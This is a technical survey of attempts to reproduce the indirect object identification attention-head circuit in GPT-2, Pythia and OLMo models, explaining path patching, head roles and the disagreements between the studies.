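# Reproducing the indirect object identification circuit across model families, scales and training checkpoints

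## The task, the original circuit and what counts as reproducing it

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models make predictions. A prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again, and breaks off where the other person's name belongs. If the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model, and attributed most of it to 26 of the model's attention heads. They called this set a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour.

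The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. GPT-2 small is a single training run of one design, and a circuit found there has so far been established only for that run. Researchers call a circuit universal if separately trained models also learn it. If the IOI circuit is universal, we can learn something about larger models by analyzing a small one; otherwise, we have to analyze each model separately.

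### The task and its scores

Four positions in the prompt matter, and the literature labels them as follows:

When Mary (**IO**) and John (**S1**) went to the store, John (**S2**) gave a drink to (**END**)

IO is the indirect object, the name that occurs once. S is the repeated name, and S1 and S2 are its first and second mentions. END is the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from lists of 20 common words. They used each template with the two names in either order, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first name or always picking the second.

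At END, a model gives every token (word or word-piece) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. If Mary (IO) gets 15, John (S) gets 12 and "the" gets 16, the logit difference is +3, which makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John (e³ ≈ 20). The model's top choice is "the", but its score doesn't affect the logit difference.

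Forced-choice accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive logit difference. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports it alongside the mean logit difference because the two metrics can rank models differently. For example, a model with logit differences of +4, +1, +0.5 and −2.5 on four prompts has 75% accuracy and a mean of +0.75. A second model with +0.2 on every prompt has 100% accuracy but a mean of only +0.2.

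GPT-2 small does well on both forced-choice and whole-vocabulary measures. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, with IO ahead of S 99.3% of the time and an average probability of 49% for the correct name. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary can be far lower than forced-choice accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that OLMoE 1B-7B prefers IO to S on 99.6% of prompts but ranks IO first among all tokens on only 58.6%, mostly because function words and punctuation outrank both names on the rest.

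Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks IO above S on only 57% of prompts, and concludes that the model can't do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% figure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8% for the same OpenAI model and five retrained copies. Xu's low figure is most likely due to the prompts or the scoring.

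### Attention heads

All the models here are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position in the prompt. Each list starts out encoding the token and its position, and each layer in turn adds to its numbers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model computes the logits from the final list at END. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately). Researchers label the 144 heads as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

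Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. A head computes a *query* at the position where it writes, and a *key* and a *value* at that position and every earlier one. Each of these positions gets a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position where it writes. Head 9.6, for instance, writes at END, where its query matches the key at "Mary" well. The value at "Mary" carries the identity of the name, so the head's output raises Mary's logit.

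An earlier head can therefore change a later head through the later head's query (where it attends from END), keys (how strongly each position attracts attention) or values (what it reads from the positions it attends to). Much of the description of the IOI circuit is about which of these routes a given head uses.

### Path patching

The simplest causal test of a head is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on one prompt, swaps in the head's output from a different prompt, lets everything downstream recompute, and checks the logits. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the result doesn't show whether the head affected the logits directly or by changing a later head. Path patching separates the two by measuring one route, from a *sender* head to a chosen *receiver*, using four forward passes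 (runs of the model).

The original prompt and its alternative differ in one word. The original ends "John gave a drink to", so the answer is Mary, while the alternative ends "Mary gave a drink to", so the answer is John.

1. **Run the alternative prompt** and store the output of every head.
2. **Run the original prompt** and store the output of every head.
3. **Run the original again with one head changed.** The sender gets its stored "Mary gave" output. The analyst freezes every other head at its stored "John gave" output, lets the MLPs recompute, and records what now arrives at the receiver.
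4. **Run the original a last time, changing only the receiver's input** to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computes normally. The analyst reads off the logit difference and compares it with the unpatched one.

If the unpatched logit difference is +3.0 and the fourth pass gives +1.8 (invented numbers again), then replacing the information on that route lowered the logit difference by 1.2. If the logit difference rises, the route was working against the correct answer. Because the third pass freezes all other heads, the change cannot reach the receiver through any of them. It can still pass through MLPs, so "direct" here means "without another attention head in between". Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

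The choice of alternative prompt affects what the method can detect. Merullo and colleagues explain the procedure with a swapped pair of this kind, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the "John gave" and "Mary gave" pair itself as clean and corrupted input. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the names with three unrelated random ones, so that no name repeats. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so a head that signalled only that a name repeats, without indicating which or where, would give the same output on both and appear to have no effect. With three different names, that signal disappears and the method can detect the head. A swapped pair pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer, so it can make the logit difference negative, whereas random names would mostly shrink it.

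### Working backwards through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it sharply.

The first three are the **name mover heads**. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on IO, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

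Copying alone doesn't explain why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at END. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the strongest effects. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, so they called the four **S-inhibition heads**. From END, these heads place about half of their attention (0.51) on S2, the second "John".

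What they pass on has two parts, a token signal (the repeated name is John) and a position signal (the earlier mention sits in this place). Wang and colleagues pulled the two apart by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from specially built prompts:

| Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 |
| random name | original | 2.45 |
| original | reversed | −0.99 |
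| reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues fitted a simple sum of the two signals to these results, with position weighted more than twice as heavily as token identity. Reversing both signals makes the model prefer John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

The S-inhibition heads attend very little to S1, so other components must have moved the information about its position to S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at S2 identified four more heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are **duplicate-token heads**, which attend from S2 back to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1. This pattern is characteristic of **induction heads**, a type known from earlier work, which attend to the token that followed a previous copy of the current token. Induction heads depend on **previous-token heads**, which record at each position the token that came before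 it. Path patching into the induction heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads.

The evidence is weaker for the heads earlier in this chain. Wang and colleagues ran several kinds of test on the name movers, but for the duplicate-token and induction heads they relied mainly on attention patterns and patching. They listed checks on these heads' weights that they had skipped for lack of time. They also didn't work out how an induction head, known for predicting the next token, produces a position signal in this circuit.

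The full list has seven classes:

| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Attends | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from the token after S1 to S1 | lets induction heads find that token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from S2 to S1 | marks the name as repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from S2 to the token after S1 | the same signal by another route |
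| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from END to S2 | steers name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from END to IO | raises IO |
| Copy suppression | 10.7, 11.10 | from END to names | lowers the name attended to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from END to names, in varying ways | fills in when name movers fail |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are marginal members of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found them through the S-inhibition heads' keys and called them fuzzy because their attention patterns are blurred.

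The copy suppression heads, which the original study called negative name movers, attend to a name and lower its logit. In GPT-2 small that name is mainly the correct one, so the heads make the model worse at the task. With both heads (10.7 and 11.10) removed, the logit difference of the isolated circuit is 4.07. Restoring only 10.7 lowers it to 3.13, and restoring only 11.10 lowers it to 3.27. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads hedge the prediction and so limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The mechanism isn't necessarily harmful, and in some larger models heads of this type improve performance on the task.

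When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers classified the eight strongest of these that didn't already belong to another class as backup heads. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both, and the other two mostly follow the repeated name.

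With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. This doesn't settle whether the list is complete, because a reduced version with 13 heads, lacking the backup and copy suppression heads and the three fuzzy ones, scores about as well. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compares the two. They agreed when heads were removed at random or a whole class at a time, but a search for removals that would expose disagreement found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't cover. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, although knocking out all of them after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

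So the circuit that a replication tries to reproduce is not precisely defined. The name movers and S-inhibition heads are well established, but the list of backup name movers depends on a cut-off (an effect above 2%) that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

### What a replication can match

"The circuit replicates" can mean several things, and studies that seem to disagree are sometimes checking different ones.

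**Head identity**, the narrowest criterion, requires that the same numbered heads matter. It makes sense within a single training run, for example between an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), or when two methods examine the same model. It has no meaning between models trained separately, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and their order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, weights included, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Which head ends up with a given job depends on the random starting weights. Pythia 160M, one of the models in later studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads like GPT-2 small, but its head 9.6 has no more in common with GPT-2 small's 9.6 than with any other head. When models have different numbers of layers and heads, their head numbers don't even line up.

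The other four things can be compared across models, since none of them depends on the numbering.

A head's **role** covers where it attends, what it writes, and whether removing it hurts performance on the task. These criteria can conflict. Backup heads such as 10.10 attend and write much as name movers do but contribute little while the name movers are working, so they would count as name movers by attention alone but not by direct effect. Tigges and colleagues make a related distinction between the heads that do a job and the algorithm those heads carry out together, which can stay the same when the heads change.

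**Wiring** means which roles feed which, and through which inputs. The original claim is that S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' *queries*, and that duplicate-token and induction heads act on the S-inhibition heads' *values*. Another model could have heads of every type but connect them differently. Only a test of the connections, such as path patching, can detect this, and any mistake in labelling the roles carries over into the test.

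**Size of effect** is how much of the behaviour depends on a role. Raw logit differences aren't on a common scale across models, so a share of each model's own baseline is more useful. The figures being compared also have to come from the same method. GPT-2 small's name movers are among the strongest influences on the output when measured by path patching, but knocking out all three lowers the logit difference by 5%. Both results are correct, so a replication that compared its knockout figure with another study's path patching figure would find a false discrepancy.

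**Timing in training** is when a role appears relative to the behaviour and to the other roles. Measuring it requires checkpoints. Comparisons across model families also need a common measure of training progress, normally the number of training tokens, because the number of tokens per step varies.

Equal performance is weak evidence for any of the five items on this list. He et al. replaced the outputs of heads at END with their outputs on a prompt with a different answer, and looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model to that answer more than 90% of the time. That set has three heads in GPT-2 small but two in each of the five retrained copies, even though their accuracy is almost the same.

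### The models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with one checkpoint of each, so researchers can compare sizes but not stages of training. After GPT-2 small, the most important version for IOI is GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters.

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for questions that can't be studied with GPT-2. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then trained all eight again on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers 300 billion. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000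 (roughly 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens), so anything that forms and disappears in that interval can't be observed.

Larger Pythia models don't always have more heads. The 410-million-parameter model has 384, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 128. Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in ways that could affect a circuit. It encodes word position with rotary embeddings applied inside the attention computation, and the heads and MLP in each layer process the same input in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs the heads first. Any of these differences, or the training text, could explain a difference between the IOI circuits of GPT-2 and Pythia.

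The original Pythia suite has one training run for each model size and dataset. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) added the PolyPythias, 45 runs that use nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and provide about 7,000 new checkpoints. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights or the order of its data.

In a project called Mistral (unrelated to the French company), Stanford CRFM (2021), the Center for Research on Foundation Models, trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 Medium. Each copy had a different seed and was trained for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training text, with 610 checkpoints saved per run. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists the runs by name, from Alias to Expanse for the small models and from Arwen to Eowyn for the medium ones. The models aren't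 exact copies of OpenAI's. Several early runs crashed because attention scores grew too large for the number format, and the fix included scaling those scores down more in deeper layers. If all five small models differ from OpenAI's GPT-2 small in the same way, the cause may therefore be the training setup rather than the seed.

The last family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with their training text and hundreds of checkpoints. The smaller model has 16 layers with 16 heads each, and the larger has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Both trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, over six times as many as Pythia. Each step covers about 4 million tokens, so an OLMo model at step 1,000 has trained on roughly as many tokens as a Pythia model at step 2,000. Xu's comparison uses a later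 1-billion-parameter release trained on different text, together with OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each OLMoE layer has 64 alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through eight of them, so only about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

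## Repeating the path patching by hand in GPT-2 Medium

In the study that described the GPT-2 small circuit, Wang and colleagues also took a first, brief look at GPT-2 Medium. They found that only a few heads act directly on the logits in the larger model too. Some of those heads did not attend to IO and S, which suggested something more complex than name moving. Wang and colleagues left this question to later work.

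Merullo and colleagues published the first full re-run in October 2023. They mainly wanted to know whether a model uses the same circuit for two different tasks. GPT-2 small did badly on their second task, so they moved to GPT-2 Medium and had to find the IOI circuit there first. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The two models share a developer, general design and training text, so they differ little apart from size and random seed.

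### Three rounds of patching

Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts, and the model scored IO higher than S on every one. They then followed the original procedure, working backwards from the logits.

The first round patched the path from each head at END to the logits and identified a large group of name movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. As a check, Merullo and colleagues compared how much a head attended to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name. The two rose together, as expected for a head that copies what it attends to, and most of the attention went to IO.

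For the second round they patched into the queries of five of these name movers and found three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third whose number is uncertain. The paper gives it as 13.14 in the path patching results, but as 13.13 in the attention patterns and a later experiment. One is presumably a misprint, so anyone reusing the circuit should test both. Choosing other subsets of name movers as receivers made no noticeable difference. Unlike the other two heads, 12.3 also lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to.

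The third round of patching, into the values of the S-inhibition heads, identified induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate-token heads such as 6.4. Merullo and colleagues confirmed these labels on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning for a head to respond to.

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
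| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, and 13.13 or 13.14 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.3, 9.9 and others |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 6.4 and others |
| Copy suppression | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | not traced |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | not tested |

In both models, induction heads come before S-inhibition heads, which come before name movers. A head can only affect later layers, so a search that works backwards could hardly have produced a different order, and the shared order isn't extra evidence for the match.

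The last two rows of the table are gaps. Merullo and colleagues write that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 Medium, but their three rounds leave out the two steps used to find the classes in those rows in GPT-2 small. They also don't report running the circuit with all other heads knocked out, so we don't know how much of GPT-2 Medium's performance the listed heads account for.

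### Head 19.1

The main difference between the two models is head 19.1, which had the largest effect of any head in the first round. It attends to S2 and lowers the repeated name's logit, which makes the model better at the task, whereas GPT-2 small's two copy suppression heads mainly lower the correct name's logit.

Merullo and colleagues patched into 19.1's queries to see what directs it to S2. The strongest influences were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which mostly differ from the heads that steer the name movers. They found no clear attention pattern in 16.0 or 18.2. So 19.1, the most important single head in GPT-2 Medium's circuit, depends on heads that nobody has explained, and the original account has no equivalent of this branch.

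It is also doubtful whether 19.1 has the same role as GPT-2 small's copy suppression heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to an earlier token when the layers before it already predict that token will come next. In IOI, this prediction comes from the name movers. By layer 19, GPT-2 Medium should be predicting "Mary", so a head with this trigger would attend to "Mary", but 19.1 attends to the second "John". Head 19.1 matches 10.7 in what it writes but differs in where it attends and which heads influence it.

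McDougall and colleagues also searched GPT-2 Medium for heads of the original kind, using only the weights. For each head, they took a query representing the prediction of a token and checked whether the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The two heads that stood out were both among the three whose direct contributions hurt IOI performance most. Since 19.1 helps performance, it shouldn't be one of those three. GPT-2 Medium therefore probably has the harmful kind of copy suppression head as well, and Merullo and colleagues' count of one active negative head is probably too low. The two studies measured a head's effect differently, so the disagreement may be partly about which effects are large enough to count.

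Merullo and colleagues suggest that head 19.1 may result from scale, with the larger model able to control its copying and suppressing heads separately. But there is only one training run of each size, so the random seed is an equally good explanation.

### Colored Objects as a test of the explanation

If the labels are right, they should predict what the same heads do on another task. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects, adapted from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A worked example comes first so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

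The same three rounds of patching revealed a similar circuit for this task. If the question is about the pencil, induction and duplicate-token heads respond to the second mention of "pencil". Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, then bring this information to END, where it directs the name movers to copy the right colour. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads take the place of the content gatherers and direct the name movers away from the repeated name. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing.

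The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. The other seven are the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1, which matter only for IOI, and the three content gatherers, which matter only for Colored Objects. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two heads.

A random set of components is a weak baseline, because many tasks involve copying or repetition. Merullo and colleagues therefore traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium. In the greater-than task, the model reads that a war lasted from 1732 to 17-something and has to supply a later year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three are also in the IOI circuit (17%) and four are also in the Colored Objects circuit (22%). In the circuit for recalling capital cities, four of the 16 components (25%) are also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are name movers.

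These figures aren't directly comparable with the 78%, because they are shares of the new circuit's heads, while the 78% is a share of all the heads in either circuit. By the second method, greater-than and IOI overlap by only about 7%. The counts are also a little uncertain, because the greater-than comparison assigns head 14.14 only to Colored Objects, although the same paper lists it among the IOI name movers. Correcting this would add one head to the overlap with IOI, so the contrast between tasks would remain.

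On Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often indicates that a head is inactive. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these four heads attended to the wrong answers, as they do in IOI, the rest of the circuit should also respond as it does in IOI, so they forced each of the four to split its attention at END equally between the two wrong colours.

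| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| the three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

No answer that had been right became wrong. Still, the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend. Any head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to will raise accuracy if researchers make it attend to the wrong answers. This is enough to explain the gain from head 19.1, and it may explain part of the gain from the S-inhibition heads, since head 12.3 also lowers the logits of what it attends to, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

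The effect on the name movers is more informative because, according to the IOI account, S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. After the intervention, the name movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most tended to have the largest direct effects in the original path patching (a rank correlation of 0.69). Head 19.1 can't have caused the shift in attention, because the main name movers are all in layer 19 or earlier. Merullo and colleagues measured the changes in attention and contribution only on the 496 prompts the model already got right. They report no control in which other heads from the middle layers attend to the wrong colours, so we can't say how much of the effect is specific to the S-inhibition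 heads.

Later work on GPT-2 small suggests why a mechanism for names would also work for colours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, split the weights of each S-inhibition head into components that each write in only one direction. One or two components carried most of the signal to name mover 9.9. They could make 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second, whatever the names were, by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a larger or smaller amount of its main component. A signal that specifies a position in a list could apply to colours just as well. They did this work in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, so this explanation remains an inference for GPT-2 Medium.

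Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium may fail to use its S-inhibition heads on Colored Objects because the information from the content gatherers arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, which leaves almost no room for the output of the first group to reach the second.

### How far one hand analysis can go

Merullo and colleagues were looking for roles they already knew, so they patched into the name movers' queries and the S-inhibition heads' values, the routes that had mattered in GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 Medium also passes information through, say, the name movers' keys, the three rounds of patching would have missed it. This kind of search works well for finding an expected circuit, but it is weak evidence that nothing else is involved.

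However, two unexpected results show that the researchers weren't simply attaching the old labels to whatever came up at each stage. The first round found head 19.1 along with the name movers. On Colored Objects, the second round found heads that do something close to the opposite of S-inhibition.

The 78% overlap depends more on the judgement of Merullo and colleagues. It counts the top 2% of heads at each stage, and they chose 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that included every head they had identified as part of either circuit. The threshold therefore isn't an independent check on which heads belong, and changing it would change the percentage. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

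A recent test only weakly supports the role labels. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) exchanged weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the predictions should change little. The researchers scored how well the published groups fit these measurements, on a scale where 1 means heads are far more interchangeable within their group than outside it and 0 means the group makes no difference. GPT-2 small's IOI groups scored 0.21. The groups for GPT-2 Medium's Colored Objects circuit scored 0.02, against −0.28 for random groups.

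The GPT-2 Medium groups are better than random, but a head is barely more interchangeable with heads in its own group than with those in the nearest other group. The test did not cover GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit, although most of the heads are the same. It may also understate how interchangeable heads are in deeper models. GPT-2 Medium's name movers are spread over at least six layers, compared with two in GPT-2 small, and moving weights between distant layers could disrupt a model even when the two heads do the same job.

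*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites the Colored Objects result as showing that circuit reuse can occur, but cautions against assuming it in a new setting. The same applies to the IOI replication. It shows that a second, larger model has name movers, S-inhibition heads and duplicate detection connected in the expected way, but one more model isn't enough to show how common that arrangement is.

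### GPT-2 Large and XL

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full path-patching analysis of IOI in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) or GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Merullo and colleagues ran only the first round of path patching on these models, from each head to the logits, and listed the ten most important heads for each task.

In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten IOI heads (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17) are also in the top ten for Colored Objects, and all five are movers. In GPT-2 XL, the two lists have no heads in common. But when Merullo and colleagues checked the XL model's IOI heads on Colored Objects, they found that four of them (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) acted as movers on both tasks, and 39.9 acted as a negative mover on both.

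They suggest that overlap shrinks with size because a larger model has more heads able to do the same job, so two tasks are less likely to use the same ones. The ten-head cut-off probably contributes too, because it keeps only 1.4% of the heads in GPT-2 Large and 0.8% in GPT-2 XL, which is stricter than the 2% used for GPT-2 Medium.

This first round can only find heads that write to the logits. It gives good evidence that name movers exist in all four sizes of GPT-2, but nobody has looked for S-inhibition heads in the two largest. Merullo and colleagues don't report which name head 39.9 lowers on IOI prompts, so we can't tell whether this head helps the model, as 19.1 does, or hurts it, as the copy suppression heads do in GPT-2 small.

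## The same analysis in fully trained Pythia models

Pythia differs from GPT-2 in its developer, training text and architecture, so finding the IOI circuit there is a harder test of universality than finding it in GPT-2 Medium. Tigges and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether circuits persist during training. To have a circuit to look for at earlier checkpoints, they reverse-engineered IOI in the fully trained Pythia 160M, then measured how well the same circuit description fitted larger models.

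The circuit analysis covers models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia 70M never learns the task. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models learn it and reach about the same final performance as the analyzed models, but the researchers left them out to save computing time.

The researchers first used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates from gradients how much each connection between components matters. It takes the same number of passes whatever the size of the model, which makes it practical for hundreds of checkpoints. They kept the highest-scoring connections and looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance. EAP-IG doesn't show what each head does or how the heads interact, so for that they went back to path patching and worked backwards from the logits. They used only 70 IOI prompts and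 found that larger sets didn't give noticeably better results.

### Rules for labelling heads

Labeling heads in several models and at many checkpoints requires fixed rules. Tigges and colleagues combined each round of path patching with a test of what the heads do.

In the first round, they patched the path from each head to the logits. They counted a head with a direct effect as a name mover if its *copy score*, a measure Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2 small, was above 10%. The score is computed by taking the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, calculating what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and converting the result to logits. The copy score is the share of names for which the name itself is among the five highest logits.

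A cut-off of 10% is low. GPT-2 small's name movers score above 95%, and even its average head, which scores somewhere below 20%, might pass. Tigges and colleagues report that their rule still left only a small set of heads. Either Pythia's other heads copy names less often than GPT-2 small's, or the direct-effect requirement excluded most of them.

The *copy suppression score* comes from McDougall and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. It measures how much of a head's effect survives when the analyst removes everything the head does except copy suppression. For each token the head attends to, the analyst keeps only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. The analyst also keeps only the 5% of attended tokens that the model already predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest of the output with averages. The score compares two distances from the model's normal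 predictions:

score = 1 − (distance with only copy suppression left) / (distance with the whole head knocked out)

If knocking out the head shifts the predictions by 0.10, and reducing it to copy suppression shifts them by 0.04 (invented numbers), the score is 60%. The shifts are averages over ordinary web text, so a high score doesn't depend on how the head behaves in IOI.

Tigges and colleagues again set the cut-off at 10%, but one of their plots shows the copy suppression scores of heads in Pythia 160M on an axis that ends at 0.006, or 0.6%. If the plot shows the score as defined, no head comes close to 10%. The plot may use a different scale, but the paper doesn't mention one.

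For the second round they patched into the name movers. They then removed the position signal from each head that had an effect, leaving its token signal in place. The head counted as an S-inhibition head only if this did all of the following:

1. lowered the logit difference through the name movers,
2. reduced the name movers' attention to IO,
3. increased their attention to S.

This is the most convincing of the rules because it tests what the head does in the task itself. But it assumes that the position signal matters, as it did in GPT-2 small, so a head that passed on only the identity of the repeated name would fail.

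The third round, into the S-inhibition heads, used a looser rule because the heads at this stage can be scattered through the model. A head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. Each score measures how strongly a head shows the corresponding attention pattern on a repeating sequence. The researchers then checked the attention patterns by eye.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the circuit includes heads that hurt performance. Its main text includes a head only if removing it lowers the logit difference, but its appendix also has a class for negative name movers. The published circuit contains two harmful heads, so the appendix is probably closer to what the researchers did.

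### The heads in Pythia 160M

The final circuit has 14 heads. Haklay and colleagues list them by role:

| Role | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | none | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Copy suppression, helpful | 8.9 | none |
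| Copy suppression, harmful | 9.1, 9.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | none listed | eight heads |

Tigges and colleagues call head 9.1 a negative name mover and head 9.5 a negative copy suppression head. The table groups them because both labels referred to the same heads in GPT-2 small. The label on head 2.6 is disputed.

Both models have 12 layers, so we can roughly compare where each role appears. The induction heads, S-inhibition heads and earliest name movers all appear about one layer earlier in Pythia 160M.

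The most obvious difference is that the analysis found no duplicate-token heads in Pythia 160M, where the S-inhibition heads seem to get their information about the repeated name from induction heads alone. The threshold for duplicate-token heads was low enough that even a weak one should have passed, which makes their absence more convincing. Some could still have gone undetected if the path patching used the same swapped prompts as the circuit search, because swapped prompts can't reveal a head that signals only that a name repeats. The larger Pythia models do have duplicate-token heads, so the family as a whole doesn't lack them. The analysis included only one 160M run, so the absence could come from the model's size or from its random seed.

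Copy suppression also works differently in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's copy suppression heads help with IOI by lowering the prediction of the wrong name. They suggest that the model already predicts both names strongly when these heads act, and that the heads lower the one that occurs more often. Of the copy suppression heads in Pythia 160M, only 8.9 lowers the wrong name. Heads 9.1 and 9.5 lower the correct name, as 10.7 and 11.10 do in GPT-2 small.

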